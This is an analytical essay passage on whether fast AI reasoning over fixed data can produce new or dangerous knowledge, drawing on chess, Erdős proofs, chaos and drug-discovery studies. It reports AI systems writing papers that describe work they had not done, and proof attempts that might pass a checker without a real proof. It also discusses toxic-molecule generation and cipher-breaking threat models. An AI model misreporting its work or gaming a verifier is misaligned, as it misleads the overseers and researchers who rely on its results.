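In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) compared the value of extra searching with the value of extra data. They listed 11,250 rules that each generate a string of zeros and ones, and chose 48 as targets. For each target, they gave a program the first 16 digits of the string and had it predict the next 64. They never gave it more digits, but they let it try longer and longer candidate rules.

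The extra searching helped. The best method, a plain average over all rules that fitted the 16 digits, eventually got 74.8% of the later digits right. A small neural network trained on the same digits got 54.4%, and guessing would get about 50%. But the method that found the exact rule most often did so for only 37.5% of the targets. Singling out one of 11,250 rules takes log2(11,250), or about 13.5 bits. The 16 digits supplied more bits than that, but the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous targets, so some of those bits did not help separate the rival rules.

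In another test, the program started with eight digits and went through 14 rounds. When it added its own predictions to its evidence, its predictions were perfectly consistent with each other, but it still got only 53.8% of the later digits right, about the same as at the start. When it received one true digit per round, chosen at random, it reached 99.0%. When it could request the digit with the least certain prediction, it reached 100% and found every rule.

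These were toy problems, the true rule was always on the list, and some of the methods were the authors' own. The result still clearly illustrates the limit on what can be worked out from fixed data. Searching let the program do much better than guessing, and then 14 well-chosen bits from outside achieved what no further thought about the original eight could have. The result also shows why it matters whether a system with bounded input may ask for more data, since a good request can be much more useful than a random one.

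### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky concluded from his story about the aliens that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's, but the machine would be considering it directly. It might guess the theory from one frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

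It takes at least three video frames to show acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about half a centimetre by the second and 2.2 centimetres by the third. It falls farther between the second and third frames than between the first and second, which shows that it is speeding up but not why.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued that Yudkowsky's claim is wrong or at least misleading. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. titotal grants that the machine can do any mathematics it needs, can work out how the file encodes a picture, and might even infer solid, three-dimensional objects from two frames of a slowly turning apple.

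The first difficulty is Newton's central idea, that all masses attract one another. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about 1.3 billionths of a metre. (titotal gives about a tenth of that, apparently from using the force as the acceleration without dividing by the apple's mass.) If each pixel covers a millimetre, the movement is about a millionth of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the pull between the apples. Two apples dropped side by side would appear to fall straight down without approaching each other, which would look like evidence against Newton to a machine with no information about the Earth.

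Several other theories explain the fall as well as Newton's does. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might attract the ground through some unseen property like electric charge, or things might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. The machine also couldn't check that gravity weakens with the square of distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about one part in three million over a one-metre drop. titotal then revealed that both pictures illustrating the post were generated by software that contained no law of gravity.

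Each extra frame of video helps less than the last. titotal asks what the twenty-first frame adds to the first twenty. It makes the value for the acceleration slightly more accurate. If the errors in the frames are independent, averaging n frames divides the error by the square root of n. Improving the accuracy a millionfold would take a trillion frames, or about a thousand years of video. Even that many frames would not be enough if the apples altered the airflow in a way that pushed them together, because averaging does not remove an error that is the same every time.

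Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, makes the disagreement more precise. The odds of one theory against another after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the observation is under the first theory than under the second. If it is equally probable under both, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a million such observations.

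Yudkowsky's standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that needs infinite computing power. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It therefore gives general relativity some weight before it receives any frame of the apple. If "consider" means giving a hypothesis some weight, Yudkowsky is right, but the three frames have contributed very little. Suppose general relativity takes 100 bits more to write down than a simpler rule that predicts the same frames. Its odds against that rule are then about one in 10^30, and the video does not improve them.

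As titotal argues, the machine would have no good reason to believe the theory, and a theory with odds that low is no use to anyone who wants to build something. Yudkowsky probably meant something in between, that the machine would produce a short list of ideas worth testing, which is more plausible than titotal allows. Yudkowsky points out that Riemann had invented the geometry before Einstein needed it. One of titotal's own rival theories is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, and Einstein's path to general relativity began with nearly the same idea, that a person in a closed box cannot tell steady acceleration from gravity. A very fast mind might well reach that idea from footage of a falling apple.

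To go further, the AI would still need measurements that a video of an apple doesn't contain, such as those used to test general relativity. One of the main tests used the orbit of Mercury, which drifts from Newton's prediction by about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Another used photographs that astronomers took during an eclipse to measure the bending of starlight, which is 1.75 arcseconds for light that grazes the Sun.

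A language model starts from a much better position than the machine with the webcam. Its training data contains the results of centuries of experiments, including the work on Mercury, the eclipse and Cavendish's experiment, so it does not need to deduce general relativity. titotal agrees that no real artificial general intelligence would be as constrained as the machine with the webcam. The dispute is still relevant to questions nobody has investigated, where existing writing may be as uninformative as the apple was about general relativity.

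A model trained on text can also learn a kind of reasoning that writing the text did not require. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with a murder mystery, an example they borrow from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author may have chosen the murderer first and added the clues afterwards, but a model that has to predict the name must work it out from the clues.

### Forecasts that speed cannot extend

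A machine may have the right laws and still be unable to predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error δ in the starting measurements grows exponentially at a rate λ, reaching δe^(λt) after a time t. A forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some tolerance Δ, so the forecast horizon is about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose that errors double every two days, the starting temperature is accurate to 0.1 degrees, and a forecast is useful until it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. The error can double five times before it reaches that limit, so the forecast is useful for ten days. A computer that runs a million times faster finishes the forecast sooner but doesn't make it useful for longer, because speed doesn't change the starting error or how quickly it grows. Instruments that are 32 times more accurate would add ten days, and instruments that are a million times more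 accurate would add only about 40.

Speed helps a little at the start. A faster machine can combine old measurements more carefully, which reduces δ, the error in its estimate of the present state, until it has extracted all the information they contain. Any further improvement requires new measurements. With a live feed, the machine could correct its forecast every day, but with only a fixed archive, its estimate of the present becomes steadily less accurate.

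Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer who can't predict the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead can still learn how often it will be in each kind of state. A system with old weather records could estimate how many severe storms will hit a coast in ten years without knowing the date of any of them. It could use that estimate to choose the most vulnerable town, but not to pick a day next year for an attack that depends on a storm.

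### What a millionfold speed-up buys

The last limit applies even when the data contain the complete answer. A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2^n possible combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work of trying them all. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. The table shows the largest problem a machine can finish in a day at a billion steps a second and at a million times that speed.

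| Task | Steps for n items | Largest n in a day | Largest n when a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every item once | n | 86 trillion | 86 million trillion |
| Comparing every item with every other | n² | 9.3 million | 9.3 billion |
| Checking items in every group of three | n³ | 44,000 | 4.4 million |
| Trying every combination of yes-or-no choices | 2^n | 46 | 66 |

Speed helps a great deal with tasks like the first three. A machine that can compare every paper in a library with every other may find connections that no reader would have time to notice. But speed is almost useless for tasks like the last. Encryption keys are commonly 128 bits long, and the faster machine in the table would need about ten million billion years to try every possible key of that length.

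Finzi and colleagues saw this growth in an experiment. They applied rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells and asked a language model to predict the result while hiding some of the starting cells. The computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model were trying every combination of values for those cells.

Exhaustive search is often the worst way to solve a problem. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, too many for any computer to try. Yet merge sort, a standard method, puts any pack in order with at most 249 comparisons of two cards, because each comparison rules out a huge number of orders at once. This is close to the theoretical minimum of about 226, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of orders.

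Finzi and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in another experiment. They generated sequences in which each symbol determined the probabilities for the next, and hid some of those probabilities. The model estimated the hidden ones by counting which symbols tended to follow which, so it did not have to test every possible set of probabilities.

For many other problems, people use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually find a good answer but don't guarantee the best one. A driver with 30 deliveries starts with a reasonable route and improves it by swapping stops, rather than comparing every possible route. Most practical plans, including harmful ones, need only a good enough answer, so the bottom row of the table is a poor guide to them.

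Grosso and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which establish that no learning method can be good at all problems. They attribute the wide success of neural networks to a bias toward simple patterns, which real-world data tend to have. Encryption systems are the opposite case because their designers try to remove every pattern that could provide a shortcut.

The security of modern encryption rests on an unproven conjecture that certain calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse, whereas the data processing inequality is a theorem. A fast thinker that wanted to read a secret message would gain little by trying keys more quickly. It would do better to look for a flaw in the cipher, since a good enough flaw could save it more work than a millionfold increase in speed.

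## Games and mathematics: experiments in which a computer can check the answer

Chess and Go have too many possible games for a computer to try them all. Unlike a good cipher, though, they have patterns that a player can learn. Their rules also determine the result of every finished game, and so provide a verifier, a procedure for checking whether a proposed answer is right. This makes games the closest thing to a laboratory test of the inference claim. Researchers can give a program the rules, let it compute, and compare what it finds with what people already knew. They can now run much the same test on unsolved problems in mathematics.

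### Learning chess from the rules

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind reported that its program AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then described a more general version, AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero started with the rules of each game and learned in a loop:

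1. A neural network, whose settings are random at first, takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and scores the result by the rules.
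4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimate comes closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities come closer to those that the search produced.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Training minimises (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty on large settings. Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, and p and π are the move probabilities from the network and the search, respectively.

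The improvement comes from the fourth step. A search takes longer than the network's first estimate and usually finds better moves. By training on those moves, the network learns to suggest immediately what previously took many simulations to find, and the next search starts from these better suggestions. AlphaGo Zero worked in nearly the same way, except that each new version played the best one so far and replaced it only if it won 55% of their games.

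| Game | Training time needed to overtake an earlier champion program | Result of a 100-game match after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training |

These times depended on the 5,000 specialised chips DeepMind used to generate the games. Four hours of chess training took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The speed was mostly throughput, since separate games can run at the same time, although each version of the network still had to build on the one before. Over the full run, training drew about 2.9 billion positions from the games. A person looking at one position a second without a break would need about 91 years to see that many.

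During the matches, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero still did not lose a game, because its network directed the search to the few lines worth examining. Its speed mattered most in training, when it learned to judge positions well enough to search fewer of them.

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had independently discovered the 12 openings that people play most often. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also credit it with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. David Silver led the AlphaZero paper, so he is not a neutral judge. The games AlphaZero played gave it no information about the outside world, as the data processing inequality requires. The rules of chess already determine which moves are good, but AlphaZero had to compute which ones they were.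 So fast processing of a very short specification produced new knowledge, though none of it was dangerous.

Knowledge from one game was also of little use in another. The learning method worked for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### What more attempts can buy

Once training is over, a system's owners can still spend extra computation on a problem. They can let it work longer on one attempt, or they can have it make many attempts. Many attempts need only throughput. If each has a probability p of success and they are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, it grows as follows:

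| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Wrong answers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 10 |
| 100 | 63% | 99 |
| 300 | 95% | 297 |
| 459 | 99% | 454 |

A verifier lets the owners keep the three or so correct answers out of 300 and discard the rest. Without one, they can't tell which answers are correct, and an answer picked at random still has a 1% chance of being right.

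A common substitute for a verifier is to take the model's most frequent answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and spreads the rest over many different wrong ones. A vote over a few dozen attempts will usually find the right answer, and further attempts then add almost nothing. If the model instead gives the right answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer. Over a large set of problems, accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most frequent one, whereas with a verifier it can keep rising as attempts are added.

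The formula applies to repeated attempts at one problem, so it can mislead when used with a success rate averaged across many. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in early 2026 that AI systems succeeded in only 1% to 2% of attempts at Erdős problems, the hundreds of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The successes were concentrated among the easier problems. If a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99, it will still have solved only one after a hundred attempts at each.

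### How a proof checker works

Unlike a wrong chess move, which loses games, a wrong step in a proof can go unnoticed for years. Mathematicians used to rely on one another to find such errors, but Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer find them. The author writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved, no matter who wrote the proof or how long it is. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, and the kernel checks that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).

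A system that makes thousands of attempts may get past the checker without finding a proof, so testers need further precautions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used a tool called Comparator, which compiles each submission in isolation and rechecks it in the kernel from the start. Comparator rejects a proof that changes the statement, redefines one of its terms or adds the conclusion as an axiom.

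Writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model had resolved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the original proof could cite.

Lean also checks only the statement it receives, so somebody has to make sure it is the intended one. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem that uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. An AI agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports a different kind of mismatch. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof OpenAI released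 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but with a different argument from the paper's.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom's experiment is about as close as anyone has come to testing the inference claim under controlled conditions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing the Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. He chose only conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI then gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

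The models' input was bounded almost as strictly as possible. They worked in a container with no network connection. The container held Lean and its mathematical library, Python, an algebra program, and an archive of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. They could run calculations and have Lean check their proofs, but no person helped them and no new data arrived.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, in 15 and 16 hours, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, less systematically and with larger budgets. The table counts all of GPT-6 Astra's completed attempts at the problems it solved and at the 56 others it tried more than once.

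| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Tree patterns in graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
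| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Various | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

The first problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, but its largest number is 7 instead of 8. In 1931, Erdős asked how small the largest number can be. He conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must exceed a fixed fraction of 2^n, whatever n is. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n. Its faster successful attempt took 27 hours.

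The repeated attempts also show that the chance of success varied widely between problems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or about 7%. If every problem had the same 7% chance of being solved on each attempt, the successes would have been spread over about 13 different problems, and six out of six on one of them would have been almost impossible. Instead, the model solved two problems every time, three some of the time and the rest never. If each of the unsolved problems had even a 2% chance of being solved per attempt, all 172 attempts on them would fail only about 3% of the time. A few may still have been solvable, since three failures in a row happen about half the time when the chance of success is 20%.

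More attempts found more solutions, but the average cost per solution rose. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. According to Epoch AI, all the attempts together cost over $220,000, which is about $44,000 for each of the five solutions.

The other four models made eight attempts in total at problems 74 and 126 and failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved them in all ten of its attempts. All the models had the same archive, tools and budget, so the difference probably lay in how well they could reason about the problems. These results give no sign that running an older model for longer would have made up for its weaker reasoning. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed is a more extreme case of the same problem.

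These scores were soon out of date. By 29 October, Epoch AI's results page for the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), an unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems to produce those manuscripts.

Samuel might have said that all this was already in the archive. Adamczewski and Bloom grant that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous one. But some of the combinations are new to mathematicians. When GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solved another Erdős problem in about 80 minutes, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes.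 The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* presented this as an example of new knowledge hidden in known data. That seems right, and it is the clearest support so far for the first half of the inference claim. A theorem about sets with different sums does not support the other half, that the knowledge is dangerous.

### When no program can check the answer

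In mathematics, at least, extra computation can help even without an automatic checker. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, set ten problems in October whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. A single query to GPT-6 Astra solved seven and cost $36 for the whole set. ProofCouncil, a system built around the same model that spends far more computation on each problem, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times the cost. Because the proofs were in ordinary language, thirty experts met for two days to grade the answers of just five systems.

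The results were much worse on open-ended scientific research. Inc. Russia describes a test by Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems each worked on 15 open problems in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. They had powerful computers, internet access, no time limit and up to five restarts on each problem. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the problems' authors, and about 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, mostly because the systems described work they had not done.

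These figures are rough, because GPT-6 Astra was both a contestant and the judge, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. But the most common failing would have been much easier to catch in the Erdős test, because the Lean kernel rejects a proof if the model claims to have carried out a step but doesn't supply it.

### The objection that the world has no rule book

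The obvious objection to the successes above is that games and mathematics are fully specified, unlike the world. A chess program knows every legal move and exactly what counts as winning. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* partly attributes AI's rapid improvement at mathematics to the subject's precise rules and right-or-wrong answers, which let a model learn from its mistakes. Silver and Sutton accept the objection for AlphaZero and similar systems, writing that they mastered closed problems with a single, precise reward but never progressed to open-ended reality.

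bturtel, in *Human All Too Human*, a post on LessWrong, draws a general rule from this. To learn something that people cannot teach it, an AI has to be able to explore and to get "ground-truth feedback" on what it tries. A commenter replied that existing data almost certainly contains patterns that nobody has found, because nobody has compared all of it with all the rest. He expected a capable enough system to get at least somewhat beyond human conclusions in every field before it needed any new data.

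Both can be right, because finding an idea is a different task from confirming it. Without feedback, a fast system that found such patterns would have trouble telling which were true and which were merely plausible, and its owners would be left with the 300 answers. A wrong specification can be worse than none, as it was for Wiener's war machine.

### Whether systems can make their own training data

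AlphaZero generated its own training data, while language models learned mainly from text that people had written. Researchers disagree about whether that dependence on human data will hold AI back. Silver and Sutton think it will. They argue that models that only imitate people cannot go far beyond them, and that developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. They propose training systems on data from their own experience. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

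Their argument for experience outside mathematics is partly historical. A system trained on human thought 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and one trained 1,000 years ago in religious terms. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas. They write that an AI that cannot do the same will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

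The need for experience is a serious problem for a system with bounded input, but AlphaProof got its experience entirely inside a computer. Where a computer can check the answers, a confined system can get all the experience it needs. Silver and Sutton's historical examples are all about the physical world, which has no such checker.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, is more optimistic about how fast AI could get past these limits, and correspondingly more worried. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he argues roughly as follows:

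1. AI systems will first become very good at AI research, which they can practise inside a data centre.
2. They will use that skill to design a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does.
3. A learning method that works on one kind of task tends to work on others, even though a network trained on one task does not.
4. The new method will therefore work on most real jobs, given a modest amount of data from each.

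Davidson acknowledges two sources of delay. First, today's models understand current techniques partly because people have written so much about them, but nobody will have written about the techniques that AI invents. Second, it is harder to create training data that surpasses the best human work than to collect that work. He expects these delays to be fairly minor and would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the fast phase of progress.

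His argument depends mostly on his third premise, and AlphaZero is one of his examples for it. AlphaZero supports the premise less than it seems to, because its method worked for both chess and Go only with a perfect simulator of each game. The neural-network design behind language models is a better example because it also works for images and sound, which have no fixed rules like those of a game. But each of those uses needed a lot of real data.

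Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts Davidson's view with those of several sceptics. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, said that much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because it is unspoken knowledge in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Dwarkesh Patel suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI models, said that a shortage of human experts already limits how fast it can build them. The sceptics' best example is self-driving cars, which have needed vastly more practice than the roughly 20 hours a teenager takes to learn to drive. Safety has limited how fast the car companies could get that practice.

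Davidson proposes collecting the missing data by having 1,000 people in each job record their work for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience of that job. This may well be feasible, but it depends on people agreeing to supply the recordings. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to about a system with bounded input. Both expect it to need information that only the outside world can provide, and they disagree mainly about how much it would need and how long that would take to collect.

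### Code, biology and politics

Code is the field most like mathematics. A computer can check whether a program works by running it, and Transformer notes that this is why developers can create training data for coding so easily. A system with a copy of a program can test thousands of ideas about it at full speed, without a network connection or asking anyone. Ordinary tests are a weaker verifier than Lean, since a program can pass every test and still fail in a situation its author did not think of. But someone trying to break a program needs only one method that works, and can confirm it by trying it on the copy.

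The same is true of the 600-digit products used in encryption, since anyone can check a proposed pair of primes by multiplying them. A fast general method for finding the primes would be pure mathematics, easy to verify and very harmful if misused. If such a method exists, both halves of the inference claim could hold here.

In biology, checking an answer usually requires an experiment. Suppose 1% of the drugs a system proposes would work. Its owners would need to test about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If a computer could test one a second, they would finish in five minutes. If each test takes three months in a laboratory that can run 30 at once, they would need two and a half years, however quickly the system wrote its list. The system could help much more by using existing data to choose better candidates. If 10% of them worked, 29 tests would be enough, and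 the laboratory could run them all in three months. So fast thinking can save time in biology, but only to the extent that existing data can be used to distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

Politics is harder still, because nobody can hold the same election 300 times, and people change their behaviour when they learn what someone is trying to do. A system could practise on simulated voters, but it would have to build them from records of past behaviour. Any mistake in the simulated voters would be present in every run, so a campaign might win a million simulated elections only because of that mistake.

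## Natural science: ideas from existing records and the wait for physical tests

Natural scientists have nothing like a proof checker, so they usually have to test an idea physically before they can rely on it. But the idea can come from old records. Scientists publish far more than anyone can read, so two papers can each contain half of a discovery without anyone having read both.

### Connections between papers

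Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used published papers to identify a possible treatment for Raynaud's syndrome in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In people with the syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten until the skin turns white and numb. Some papers reported that patients tended to have thicker blood, platelets that clump too easily and vessels that constrict too readily. Others reported that fish oil improved all three. The two sets of papers hardly ever cited each other, and Swanson concluded from reading both that fish oil might help. Researchers now call this method literature-based discovery. If one set of papers reports that A affects B and another reports that B affects C, then A may affect C.

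In a trial published in 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave 32 patients with Raynaud's either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks, without telling them which. Fish oil delayed the attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease. The trial was small, but it suggests that Swanson was right about only some patients, and he could not have learned which ones from the papers he had combined.

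Swanson worked at ordinary reading speed. A fast machine could look for the same pattern in every pair of topics, but 10,000 topics make about 50 million pairs. Most such chains fail because one of the effects is too weak or something else cancels it. The machine would soon have more suggestions than doctors could ever test.

*Unsupervised Word Embeddings Capture Latent Knowledge from Materials Science Literature* (Tshitoyan and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that read 3.3 million abstracts without being taught any chemistry. The program turned each word into a list of 200 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. Tshitoyan and colleagues then had the computer rank materials by how close their numbers were to those of the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity.

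To test the method, the researchers trained it only on abstracts published before a certain year and took its 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. Averaged over many starting years, those materials were about eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. This shows that the abstracts contained useful hints long before anyone acted on them. It doesn't quite show that the materials were good, because the program may partly have been predicting what scientists would find interesting. To find out, someone still had to make each material and measure it.

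### Forty thousand toxic molecules in six hours

The fish oil and thermoelectrics findings were harmless. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Urbina and colleagues, comes closer to showing that inference from existing data can be dangerous. Some of the team worked at a small American company whose software proposes molecules that might become medicines and normally avoids those it predicts will be toxic. For a conference on the misuse of new technology, the team had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above the danger threshold the team had set. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in its training data, so the search had found at least some real poisons.

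The system produced this alarming result by processing fixed data quickly, without any new measurements. But Urbina and colleagues did not make or test any of the molecules. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and a proposed molecule may be unstable or impractical to produce. Anyone who wanted to make one would need materials, equipment and skill, and would have to evade the laws that control all three. The software proposed nearly two molecules a second, but a laboratory that examined one a day would take about 110 years to examine them all.

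The list also adds less to the danger than its length suggests. Governments and terrorists already knew of several chemical weapons, and the difficulty of producing and using them has mostly stopped would-be users. A new molecule would matter more if it were much easier to make or harder to detect, but confirming that would again require testing.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

The most prominent recent case comes from the AI company Anthropic, which set up a biology laboratory in 2026. That September, it announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system of molecules in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes.

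Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues wanted to find new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* explains why they thought a language model might help. Ordinary software sorts genes by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to include. An expert can notice these by reading the sequences, but there are billions of sequences, too many for any expert to read.

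According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, the search went roughly as follows:

1. The team asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins.
2. Agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 wrote and ran their own analyses. One agent carried out each task while another reviewed it, and they opened new tasks as they went.
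3. One agent, reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".
4. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report.
5. After 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, people had 19 reports to review.

The agents processed 215.6 million tokens, or about 2,800 a second. This rate mainly reflects total throughput, since many sessions could run at once. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports Anthropic's estimate that this type of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

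Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared their unpublished results with Claude. According to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He had also worked out which RNA genes went with the enzymes more than a year earlier. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to the transcripts.

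Mestre told CNN, in emails that Scripps News quotes, that he could not prove that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. In an interview for elDiarioAR's article *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he said Anthropic's scientists might already have known of the sequences and steered the model towards them.

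Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that had already described one such enzyme and a stretch of DNA beside it that codes for no protein. Anthropic added the repeats, the partner gene and the proposal that all three belong to one family of systems.

Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats in the DNA itself, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is some evidence that the model did not simply recall Mestre's manuscript, but weaker evidence that nobody steered it towards the right enzymes. Outsiders can't settle that question without the precise prompts, which The Irish Times notes Anthropic did not publish.

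Mestre had analysed some of the same public data as Claude, including measurements from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria. Even if he is right about everything, somebody still found the pattern in existing records without collecting new samples. The dispute does cast doubt on the speed, because a 21.5-hour search would be much less impressive if it began with four years of someone else's work. The agents were also not strictly limited to the information they were given, since they could search the literature and fetch old data themselves.

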